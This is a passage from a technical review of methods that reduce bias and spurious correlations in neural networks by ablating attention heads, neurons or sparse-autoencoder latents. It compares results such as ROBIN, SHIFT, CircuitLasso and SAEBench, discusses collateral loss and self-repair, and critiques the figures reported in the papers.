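*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared this kind of removal with zeroing whole heads. The method, ROBIN, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered pronouns. The sentences come from WinoBias, a benchmark in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions.

To rank the heads, ROBIN measures how sensitive the model's confidence in the pronoun is to each head's attention weights. Write *g* for the length of the gradient on one sentence. A head's ranking score is

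score = *z*(average of *g*) + *z*(average of *g*²)

where *z* subtracts the mean over all heads and divides by the standard deviation. The squared term favours heads that respond very strongly to a few sentences. For each of the top 20 heads, ROBIN then takes the difference between the head's outputs on the two sentences of up to 400 pairs. It finds the four directions that account for most of these differences and projects them out whenever the model runs.

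The bias measure is the gap between the model's confidence in the two versions of a sentence, averaged over pairs and multiplied by 100. The second figure in each cell is perplexity on Wikipedia text. (For the two BERT models, which fill in masked words, it is a similar quantity that isn't comparable with GPT-2's.)

| Bias gap / perplexity | Intact | 20 heads zeroed | Subspace removed from 20 heads |
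|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 13.6 | 2.2 / 25.2 | 2.5 / 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 / 12.1 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 19.1 / 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 126.2 | 4.5 / 311.9 | 7.0 / 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 71.4 | 10.5 / 96.3 | 9.8 / 75.6 |

In GPT-2, zeroing raised perplexity by 35% and subspace removal raised it by 6%, for about the same reduction in bias. In DistilGPT-2, zeroing reduced the gap further but more than doubled perplexity. The distilled models have only 72 heads each, so zeroing 20 removes over a quarter of them.

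The zeroed heads came from a slightly different ranking, which used only the average of *g*. But any two of Jahan's rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the ablation method probably explains most of the difference in perplexity. Applying both kinds of ablation to the same heads would have settled this. A control with four random directions per head would also help, since removing 4 of 64 dimensions may do little damage whichever ones they are.

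The paper also states that zeroing whole heads can raise GPT-2's loss by up to 8 times, but its table shows that zeroing 20 heads raises the loss by 1.35 times for GPT-2 and at most 2.5 times for any model. The 8-times figure could only be right if zeroing fewer heads raised the loss far more than zeroing 20.

The evidence that ROBIN reduces bias is weaker than the evidence that it preserves perplexity. Jahan used WinoBias sentences to rank the heads, find the subspaces and measure the result, and acknowledges that the repair may therefore be specific to those sentences. StereoSet, a benchmark covering gender, race, profession and religion, provides a partial check. It measures how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence, and 50% means no preference. Results varied by category, but the overall score moved slightly away from 50% in all four models, for example from 60.2% to 61.7% in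 GPT-2.

The gap can also shrink because the model becomes less confident in general, just as a bias score based on toxicity can fall because the model becomes less toxic overall. The ranking makes this more likely because it averages *g* over both sentences without comparing them, so it finds heads that matter for predicting pronouns, whether or not they favour one gender.

Subspace removal made the models 7% to 11% slower. Multiplying the projection into the head's output weights once would avoid this slowdown.

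### Sparse autoencoders

ROBIN needs to know which attribute to remove and needs paired sentences that isolate it. A sparse autoencoder looks for interpretable directions without being told what they should mean. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions at a time:

*x* = *b* + sum of *fᵢ*(*x*) *vᵢ* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *vᵢ* is a learned direction, called a latent, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is its activation, which is zero on most inputs. *b* is a constant vector, and *ε*(*x*) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of *ε* plus a penalty on the total activation, and this penalty keeps most activations at zero.

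Marks and colleagues trained such autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 coordinates. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents. Human raters scored the interpretability of latents and neurons from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 53 and random neurons 33. Among those with the largest effects on a task about biographies, latents averaged 82 and neurons 36. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find both harder to interpret.

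Ablating a latent means setting *fᵢ* to zero, which subtracts *fᵢ*(*x*) *vᵢ* from the activation. This is narrower than projecting out *vᵢ*, because it changes nothing on inputs where the latent is off and leaves anything the other latents contribute along *vᵢ*.

### A profession classifier that learned gender

Marks and colleagues used latents to repair a classifier. Their method, SHIFT, was based on the ablation of location heads in CLIP. They used data from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the words of the biography.

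SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss on the training biographies, and keep those with a large effect in either direction.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Ablate the latents judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, refit the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, leaving the language model unchanged.

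Zeroing every latent in turn would take too long, so the effects were estimated from gradients. The estimate for a latent is −*fᵢ* times the gradient of the loss with respect to *fᵢ*, averaged over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

This ranking doesn't separate gender from profession, because the two always coincide in the training data. A latent for "she" and a latent for nursing both help the classifier, so both rank highly. Only the person in step 2 supplies the information that gender is irrelevant. Of the 67 latents that passed the threshold, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including one that responds to words about women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. The latents they kept include one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".

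| Accuracy on the balanced test set (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50% means that the answers don't depend on gender. Judging by its figures, the original classifier was right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT removed most of the dependence on gender, and refitting brought the classifier's figures close to those of one trained on balanced data.

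Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. For the neuron row, they instead used the balanced labels to choose the 55 neurons with the most effect on gender. Using these labels should have been an advantage over SHIFT, but the result was much worse.

They also used the balanced labels to choose 55 latents, which gave the same 88.5% profession accuracy as human judgement. The paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for that version, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT. But with four groups of equal size, the version's other two figures imply a worst-group accuracy of at least about 68%, so the listed gap is poor evidence that choosing latents by human judgement works better than using labels.

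Gender is an easy feature to find in this test because many of the latents detect pronouns and names, which a person can recognise at a glance. The paper doesn't include the natural baseline of deleting those words from the biographies. A spurious feature that nobody thinks to look for, or that has no obvious words associated with it, would be a harder test of step 2.

### Larger models and a cheaper ranking

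Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also proposed a faster way to rank latents, called CircuitLasso. It takes the latents at one layer and fits a linear classifier that minimises

prediction loss + *λ* × sum of |*Aᵢ*|

where *Aᵢ* is the weight on latent *i*. The penalty sets most weights to zero or close to it, and the remaining latents are ranked by the size of their weights. A person then picks out the ones related to gender, as in SHIFT.

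CircuitLasso collects activations in one forward pass and needs no gradients through the language model. Excluding the time for human inspection, it took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
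| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then refitted | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The two rankings lead to similar accuracy, so the one that needs less compute seems good enough here. But without refitting, SHIFT still left Gemma-2-2B wrong on more than half of its worst group. Gender accuracy fell to 51.6%, which suggests the classifier had largely stopped using gender, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%. This may be because gender was enough to predict profession in the training data, so the classifier could fit that data without learning the right weights for other features.

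Refitting solves this, but the autoencoder may not be needed. The concept bottleneck in the last row doesn't use one. It trains a classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and those for 20 chosen words, such as "hospital", "triage" and "tenure". In Gemma-2-9B, it did as well as the best autoencoder method. Both approaches rely on a person to decide what is relevant. Choosing 20 words for a profession takes much less work than inspecting dozens of latents, but it works only if the person can name the wanted concept in advance.

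SHIFT changes the activations inside the language model, whereas CircuitLasso leaves the model unchanged and zeroes the latents as they enter the classifier. CircuitLasso is therefore closer to choosing input variables for a classifier than to removing a component, and it wouldn't make the model's own text less biased.

### Automated scoring and the number of latents

Human inspection makes SHIFT hard to repeat at scale. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it by ranking latents on gender directly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads gender from the activations, and scored each latent by

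score = (*vᵢ* · *P*) × (mean activation on one gender − mean activation on the other)

where *P* is the probe's weight vector. If a latent's direction has an inner product of 0.5 with the probe, and it averages 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.4 on men's, its score is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. A latent that is equally active for both genders scores zero.

They also tried filtering latents by having a language model judge what each one meant. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, but results with and without the filter were highly correlated (0.81), so the filter is optional. The automated version needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without, so it is more a test of autoencoders than a practical way to repair a model.

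Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made this test part of a larger benchmark under the name spurious correlation removal. The result is a normalised score:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means ablation did as well as training on the right labels. By this formula, SHIFT's result on Pythia-70M would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and its result on Gemma-2-2B would score 0.13.

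Scores can be far lower when the ablation is smaller. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) ablated the top 20 gender latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, for four pairs of professions. This closed between 0.3% and 6.6% of the gap, depending on the pair and the kind of autoencoder. SHIFT ablated 55 latents spread through the whole model and used autoencoders trained on 20 times as much text, so the two experiments differ in more than the number of latents. Still, the contrast shows that ablating a short list of latents can achieve little when many latents carry the feature.

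There is no settled number of latents to ablate. SAEBench tests sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and uses 20 for its main results because a person could inspect that many. Comparisons between types of autoencoder give similar results with 5 to 50 latents, but those results no longer hold at 500. In the earlier study, Karvonen and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents before differences between autoencoders became clear.

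For most designs in SAEBench, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 lowered the score when a fixed number of latents was ablated, although one would expect a larger autoencoder to separate concepts better. A likely reason is that larger autoencoders split a feature across more latents. Where a small autoencoder has one latent for female words, a large one may have separate latents for "she", women's names and "née", so the top 20 latents cover less of the feature. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow latents together, was an exception and generally improved with size.

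Duplicate latents cause a similar problem. Gadgil and colleagues combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For professors and nurses, the score was 0.021, compared with 0.047 for one large autoencoder with the same total number of latents. They suggest that the eight had learned many of the same gender latents, so the top 20 included duplicates. Training the eight in sequence, each on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce, raised the score to 0.066.

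Latents can also mix concepts. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the penalty on activity encourages the autoencoder to encode the general concept in the specific latent and leave the general latent inactive in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption and describe a latent for words beginning with S that fails on an arbitrary 5% of them. If a latent for nursing absorbed some of the female direction, a person would have to either keep the latent, along with some gender information, or ablate it and lose some information about nursing.

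### What the autoencoder leaves out

The error term *ε* limits any repair made with latents. In Pythia-70M it accounted for between 1% and 17% of the activation variance, depending on the location. SHIFT keeps the error in place, so the model behaves exactly as before until someone ablates a latent. Any gender information in the error survives the ablation. Dropping the error would remove that information but would also damage the model. Replacing the activations after one layer with the autoencoder's version raised the language model's loss by up to 0.58, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8.

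A feature may also have no latent. Muhamed and colleagues cite large autoencoders that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. This matters for spurious features because they are often specific to one dataset and rare in the general text used to train autoencoders. To simulate this problem, Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of the latents in the Pythia-70M autoencoders and repeated the biography test. Worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%, or 57.1% after refitting. Removing latents arbitrarily is harsher than training a small autoencoder, so these figures probably overstate the loss.

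They then trained the reduced autoencoders further on text similar to five example biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8%, or 88.5% after refitting. With the same training, the full-size autoencoders reached 88.5% before refitting, which the paper presents as a 12.5-point gain over ordinary autoencoders. But the 76.0% figure for ordinary autoencoders is the original SHIFT result, in which a person chose the latents without balanced labels. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced data to choose which latents to ablate and how many, so some of the gain may come from the labels.

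Specialised training also needs much less data. It used 8 million tokens of text, while each of the original Pythia-70M autoencoders needed about 2 billion. But it has to start from general autoencoders, which researchers have released for some open models, including Gemma 2. For other models, someone has to train them first. For a single known attribute with paired examples, ROBIN's subspaces take far less compute.

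Autoencoders trained on the same activations also learn different latents. Gadgil and colleagues trained large autoencoders several times and matched each latent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was between 0.20 and 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two people who followed SHIFT exactly but trained their own autoencoders might therefore inspect and ablate quite different latents. We don't know whether their classifiers would be equally good, because the biography results above come from a single set of autoencoders for each model.

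### Removing a concept from CLIP's final embedding

In CLIP, one can skip the choice of components and remove a concept from the final image vector. This vector is a sum of contributions *cₕ*, and projection is linear, so

(sum of *cₕ*) with *v* removed = sum of (*cₕ* with *v* removed)

Removing a "water" direction from the final vector is the same as removing it from the direct contribution of every head and MLP. This requires no ranking of components, and no later layers can compensate. Ablating a location head removes everything that head contributes directly, but leaves any information about water that other heads contribute.

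However, the same direction may also help CLIP recognise the bird. CLIP classifies along the difference between its "waterbird" and "landbird" caption vectors, which probably points partly toward water. If the cosine similarity between that difference and *v* were 0.6, the projection would remove 0.6² = 36% of the difference's squared length, and with it some evidence from heads that respond only to the bird. Choosing the right direction therefore matters as much as choosing the right heads does in head ablation. Linear erasure methods such as LEACE compute the directions to remove from labelled examples of the concept.

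## Collateral loss: what else the ablated components did

Removing a "water" direction from CLIP's image vector can also remove evidence about the bird, and ablating a whole head or neuron carries the same risk. Collateral loss is any drop in wanted abilities, or rise in another bias, that an ablation causes. It comes in at least four kinds:

- General ability. The model gets worse at tasks that have nothing to do with the spurious feature, such as answering history questions.
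- Accuracy on groups that were doing well. COAR's repair on CelebA, for example, helped blond men but lowered overall test accuracy by 5 points.
- Other biases. Reducing gender bias might increase religious bias.
- Legitimate uses of the removed feature. In "Maria met John at the station, and she paid for the taxi", the pronoun's gender shows who paid. Habitat is similarly useful for recognising species, which may be why ablating CLIP's location heads lowered its accuracy on CounterAnimal.

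Choosing components more carefully can limit the damage to general ability and to other groups, but it can't prevent the loss of legitimate evidence, as with the hard-to-see waterbird.

### What the usual measures miss

The price experiment on Llama-3 checked that the pruned model still gave plausible prices. That check would catch a model that had started producing gibberish, but not much other damage.

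Perplexity averages over every token in a broad sample of ordinary text, so it barely changes when a model gets much worse at predicting a rare kind of word. Suppose one token in 200 is a pronoun whose gender the model has to work out, and an ablation lowers the probability of the right pronoun from 80% to 20%. The average loss per token rises by ln(4)/200, about 0.007, which raises perplexity by only 0.7%. ROBIN's subspace removal raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6%, and that increase could easily include unnoticed damage of this size.

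Benchmark batteries test a range of abilities, but only those their questions require. A high average, such as the 99.49% retention in *Fairness Pruning*, doesn't measure how well a model handles pronouns unless one of the benchmarks depends on them.

The measures can also disagree about which ablation did less damage. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, pruned several language models to make them smaller. One of their methods removes "sink heads", which put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text. They compared it with Wanda-SP, an existing pruning method. For Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%:

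| | Perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tasks (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.7 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Sink heads pruned | 20.6 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
| Wanda-SP | 10.8 | 57.2 | 34.4 |

Wanda-SP did far less damage when measured by perplexity but more when measured by accuracy. The loss on a single task can also be much larger than the average across tasks. Pruning sink heads lowered average accuracy by 4 points, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, by 13.

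### How averages hide losses

Suppose a classifier's data contain two groups of very different sizes, and an ablation has these made-up effects:

| | Share of data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 95% | 96 | 91 |
| Small group | 5% | 47 | 85 |
| Ordinary average | | 93.6 | 90.7 |
| Average over groups | | 71.5 | 88.0 |

Overall accuracy falls by about 3 points, while the average of the group accuracies rises by 16.5. Among 10,000 examples, the model makes 190 fewer errors on the small group and 475 more on the large group. Someone who reports only the group average or worst-group accuracy would call this a clear success, while someone who reports only overall accuracy would reject a repair that made the model usable for the small group. Overall accuracy would rise too if the small group made up more than about 12% of the cases in deployment.

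Even the full table can hide a serious loss. If the 475 new errors all fell on 1,000 images of one species instead of being spread evenly over the large group, accuracy on that species would drop from 96% to 48.5%. The reported worst-group accuracy would still be 85%, because it covers only labelled groups.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, fine-tuned three language models to reduce gender bias and then tested them on all the categories in BBQ. Some BBQ questions contain the answer, while others are ambiguous and the right choice is "unknown". Accuracy rose in every category when they pooled the two types. For physical appearance in Llama 3.1 8B, pooled accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.7%, but accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 57.6% to 43.3% while accuracy on the others rose from 68.0% to 88.2%. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance also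 fell by 11.0 points in Mistral 7B and 2.4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The fine-tuned models may have become more likely to name a person, which improves accuracy when the text supports an answer and reduces it when the text doesn't. The accuracy figures don't show whether the extra wrong answers followed stereotypes. Paraschou and colleagues also changed the models by training rather than ablation, so their result is more useful for learning how to measure collateral loss than for estimating how much ablation causes.

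### Bias neurons in multilingual models

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) tested how ablation affected both bias and general knowledge. They studied seven kinds of bias in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, although some kinds had no data in some languages. They compared two rankings of MLP neurons.

One ranking, activation probability entropy, selects neurons that are active mostly on sentences expressing one kind of bias, and rarely on other kinds or on neutral text from Wikipedia.

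The other ranking, integrated gap gradients, measures a neuron's effect on the answer. The researchers take a stereotyped sentence such as "Women are always too sensitive about things", blank out "Women", and ask the model to fill the gap. The bias on this prompt is the probability of "Women" minus the probability of "Men". If the neuron's normal activation is *w*, its ranking score is

score = (*w*/20) × sum over *k* from 1 to 20 of the slope of the bias at activation *kw*/20

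This score estimates how much the bias grows as the neuron's activation rises from zero to *w*. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.03 scores 0.06, so zeroing it should reduce the bias by about 6 percentage points. Unlike the BiasScore in *Fairness Pruning*, the score's sign depends on the neuron's effect on the output.

Gamboa and colleagues zeroed the 500 highest-scoring neurons in each model, or 0.11% to 0.14% of the total. They measured bias on ambiguous BBQ questions with a formula that simplifies to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. The knowledge test has 1,799 exam questions in the four languages.

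| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, intact | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Bias, entropy neurons zeroed | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Bias, gradient neurons zeroed | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge, intact (%) | 53.5 | 57.1 | 41.0 |
| Knowledge, gradient neurons zeroed (%) | 43.2 | 52.7 | 39.5 |

Ablating components by the gradient ranking reduced bias by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo, and lowered their knowledge scores by 10.3, 4.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. Guessing would score about 25%. Llama lost over a third of its margin above that level, Gemma about a seventh and Olmo about a tenth. Olmo's drop is roughly 27 questions, so it may be partly noise.

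Gamboa and colleagues suggest that Llama lost so much more because bias and general ability are more closely linked in it than in the other two models. But the ablation may also have disrupted Llama more for reasons unrelated to bias. Most of the chosen neurons are in its last two layers, where they act almost directly on the choice of the next word. The score is also multiplied by the neuron's activation, which favours neurons with large outputs. Zeroing such a neuron removes whatever constant amount later computation relied on. Mean ablation would help to test this explanation. A stronger effect on bias doesn't explain the differences between models by itself, because Olmo's bias fell slightly more than Gemma's while its loss of knowledge was only a third as large.

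Llama's large reduction in bias, from 0.34 to 0.00 in Filipino and from 0.21 to −0.01 in German, is also hard to interpret. A model that picked among the three BBQ answers at random would have a bias score of zero, and so would one that always answered "A", if the order of the options varied. The paper doesn't report how often the ablated model correctly answered "unknown", which would show whether it had become fairer or just worse at the task. The bias score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which the intact model was most biased, so almost any disturbance to the model's answers would tend to lower it.

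The paper reports no control with random neurons. Zeroing 500 random neurons from the same layers and repeating both tests would show how much of Llama's loss came from the choice of neurons. The ablation of entropy neurons is a partial substitute. The entropy ranking selected between 747 and 1,691 neurons per kind of bias on average, yet zeroing them reduced bias by only 1% to 20%, so disturbing many neurons isn't enough to produce the larger effect. But the paper gives no knowledge scores for this ablation.

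The chosen neurons don't seem very specific to one kind of bias. When the researchers ranked neurons separately for each kind, pairs of the resulting 500-neuron sets shared 11% to 81% of their neurons, while two random sets would share about one neuron. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that biases about gender, nationality and social class are central to how the models handle bias in general. Another possibility is that many of these neurons help fill in blanks of any kind, which would also explain some of the loss in knowledge.

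### Removing one cue can expose another

Most tests on Waterbirds involve one spurious feature, but real images usually contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They trained one model normally and another with Group DRO, giving it labels for the background but not the object. Their figures imply these accuracies:

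| Accuracy (%) | Normal training | Group DRO, background labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Only the object misleads | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| Both mislead | 29.3 | 39.5 |

Reducing reliance on the background made the model much worse when the object was misleading. Group DRO, which was given labels for both cues, reached about 75% when both were misleading. An earlier paper, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), gives a theoretical reason to expect this tradeoff between cues. In linear regression with more features than examples, retraining without one spurious feature can increase the model's reliance on others. They found the same effect on CelebA, where a lipstick classifier trained without hair colour became less robust to earrings.

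Ablation without retraining leaves the weights on other cues unchanged, so reliance can't grow in this way. But accuracy can still fall, because the removed cue may have been outvoting another misleading one. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a linear model in which each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the bird itself contributes 2, the background 4 and a watermark on the photograph 3, and the model is right if the total is positive:

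| Misleading cue | Intact model | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Watermark | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The model now misclassifies birds with a misleading watermark, which it classified correctly before, although it relies on the watermark exactly as much. In general, removing a cue of strength *s* causes the model to misclassify a group if the cue was helping that group and the group's total was positive but no larger than *s*. The lowest total always rises, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this model. Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure for these repairs, and it would not show this loss.

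Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks by randomising the backgrounds or watermarks in training images. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. With a CLIP image encoder, the average changes were also in the predicted directions.

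The losses were larger in a harder task, classifying small pictures of cats and dogs that contained four planted cues. Removing a helpful cue while another still misled the model lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Some groups also lost 8.5 points even though the remaining cues all favoured the correct answer. The animal in those pictures was hard to recognise, and the removed cue had been supplying the right answer, just as the water did for the hard-to-see waterbird. These experiments used retraining, so they don't measure what ablation would do, but with either method, removing a helpful cue can let a misleading one outweigh the remaining evidence.

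### One bias traded for another

Pruning heads to reduce gender bias usually reduced other biases too in Attention Pruning and FASP, though reducing bias on one protected attribute might still worsen it on another.

Results are worse for methods that remove a direction from a language model's activations. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four debiasing methods on ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession. Two of the methods project out a bias direction, either at the second-last layer or at each of the last five. They measured the results on StereoSet with a combined score:

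score = coherence × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, but scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of comparisons.

The combined score can fall without any increase in bias. If *S* stays at 60 and coherence falls from 90 to 80, the score drops from 72 to 64 although the preference for stereotypes hasn't changed. Smaller models generally lost more coherence, so some of the apparent trade-off between biases is probably damage to general ability. The religion results are also noisy because they depend on only 78 examples.

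The projection methods also often failed to reduce the stereotype they targeted. Projecting at one layer reduced the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, and projecting at five layers reduced it in 42.5%. Chand and colleagues computed the direction from averages over whole phrases and removed it at every token, which is a less precise edit than ROBIN's changes to selected heads. The 31.5% figure is therefore a reason to measure other biases after an ablation, but it is a poor estimate of how often a well-targeted ablation would increase them.

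### Rare groups in compressed models

Engineers often prune models to save memory and computation, and this pruning has produced much more evidence about rare groups than work on spurious features has. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, while most of the loss fell on a small set of classes and unusual examples.

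Models trained on medical images show the same pattern. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that pruned models generally lost accuracy on rare diseases earlier than on common ones, and lost more of it. Its proposed explanation is that models see common diseases so often in training that they learn several redundant ways to recognise them, but fewer for rare diseases. Pruning methods that used gradients to find important connections preserved accuracy across classes much better than methods that removed small weights or random ones.

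However, rare cases don't always suffer most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that common knowledge degraded proportionally more than rare knowledge. This may be because the models knew less of the rare material to begin with. The study also found that stereotyping shifted substantially for particular subgroups even when the overall bias score changed little. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar result in which pruning made summaries of opinions less fair even though their quality seemed intact.

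The damage also depends on how much is pruned and how. According to the review in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), Iofinova and colleagues found that moderate pruning need not increase bias in image models, but that disparities appear when pruning removes most of the weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* traces most of the uneven damage in small network-intrusion detectors to a fixable flaw in the pruning recipe. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, five of six standard methods for discarding half of CLIP's image tokens kept average worst-group accuracy within about 7% of its original value, while the sixth reduced it by 37%.

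Repairs for spurious features usually remove far less of a model than compression does, so they should do less of this damage. But if rare classes depend on fewer components, even a small ablation could remove one that a rare class needs, and neither perplexity nor a benchmark average would probably reveal the loss.

### When small edits cost little

There is good evidence that small, well-chosen ablations do hardly any harm under some conditions. Sok and colleagues removed sink heads at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, without retraining or rescaling the models afterwards. Average accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B.

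Sok and colleagues chose to remove heads that seemed to do little. Removing a bias requires ablating components that affect the output, and these are more likely to have other uses. When Sok and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, those with low sink scores caused more varied changes and occasional drops in accuracy. The effect was strongest in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads, compared with over 1,000 in each of the other two models they tested this way, and so probably has fewer to spare.

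An edit can also cause little collateral loss because it achieves little, as with the few neurons zeroed in *Fairness Pruning*. Ablating the 500 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a much larger effect on both bias and knowledge. The two studies used different models and rankings, so they don't establish how collateral loss grows with the number of neurons ablated. They do suggest reporting the benefit and the loss for the same ablated set, along with both figures for random sets of the same size.

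The most convincing cases of a large benefit with little collateral loss are COAR's repairs for a planted blue square and for text placed on images. In both, the cue was irrelevant to the right answer, so the model could ignore it without losing legitimate evidence. Gender in a sentence with two people, or habitat in a photograph of an animal, can be relevant to the right answer.

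## Redundancy and self-repair: when other components take over

An ablation can also remove too little of a feature's effect, because other components still supply the feature. With redundancy, several components carry the same feature in the intact model, and those that aren't ablated continue to supply it. With self-repair, later components change their output after the ablation and restore part of the lost effect. Both happen within a single run of the model, without retraining.

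An experimenter can distinguish redundancy from self-repair by ablating a component in two ways. The first holds every other component at its original output, so whatever remains of the feature is due to redundancy. The second lets later components recompute, and any difference from the first result is their response to the ablation.

Recovery from damaged input is a separate phenomenon. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied language models that still answered correctly after words in the prompt were deleted or misspelled. The models' components were all intact, so none had to take over for another.

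### Redundancy in heads and layers

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ablated individual attention heads in transformers without much loss of performance, and Voita and colleagues concluded that a few specialised heads matter most and the rest can be pruned. Neither result establishes redundancy by itself. A head may be dispensable because it does nothing, because another head does the same thing, or because a later component compensates for its absence. Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this last effect, called self-repair, may be part of the explanation.

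An experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues isolates redundancy better. They replaced each layer's contribution with its mean over the dataset, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy dropped quickly to zero once the last few layers were removed. In the four encoders trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were removed. Removing MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy. Later layers could not have compensated for a removed layer, because their own contributions had already been removed.

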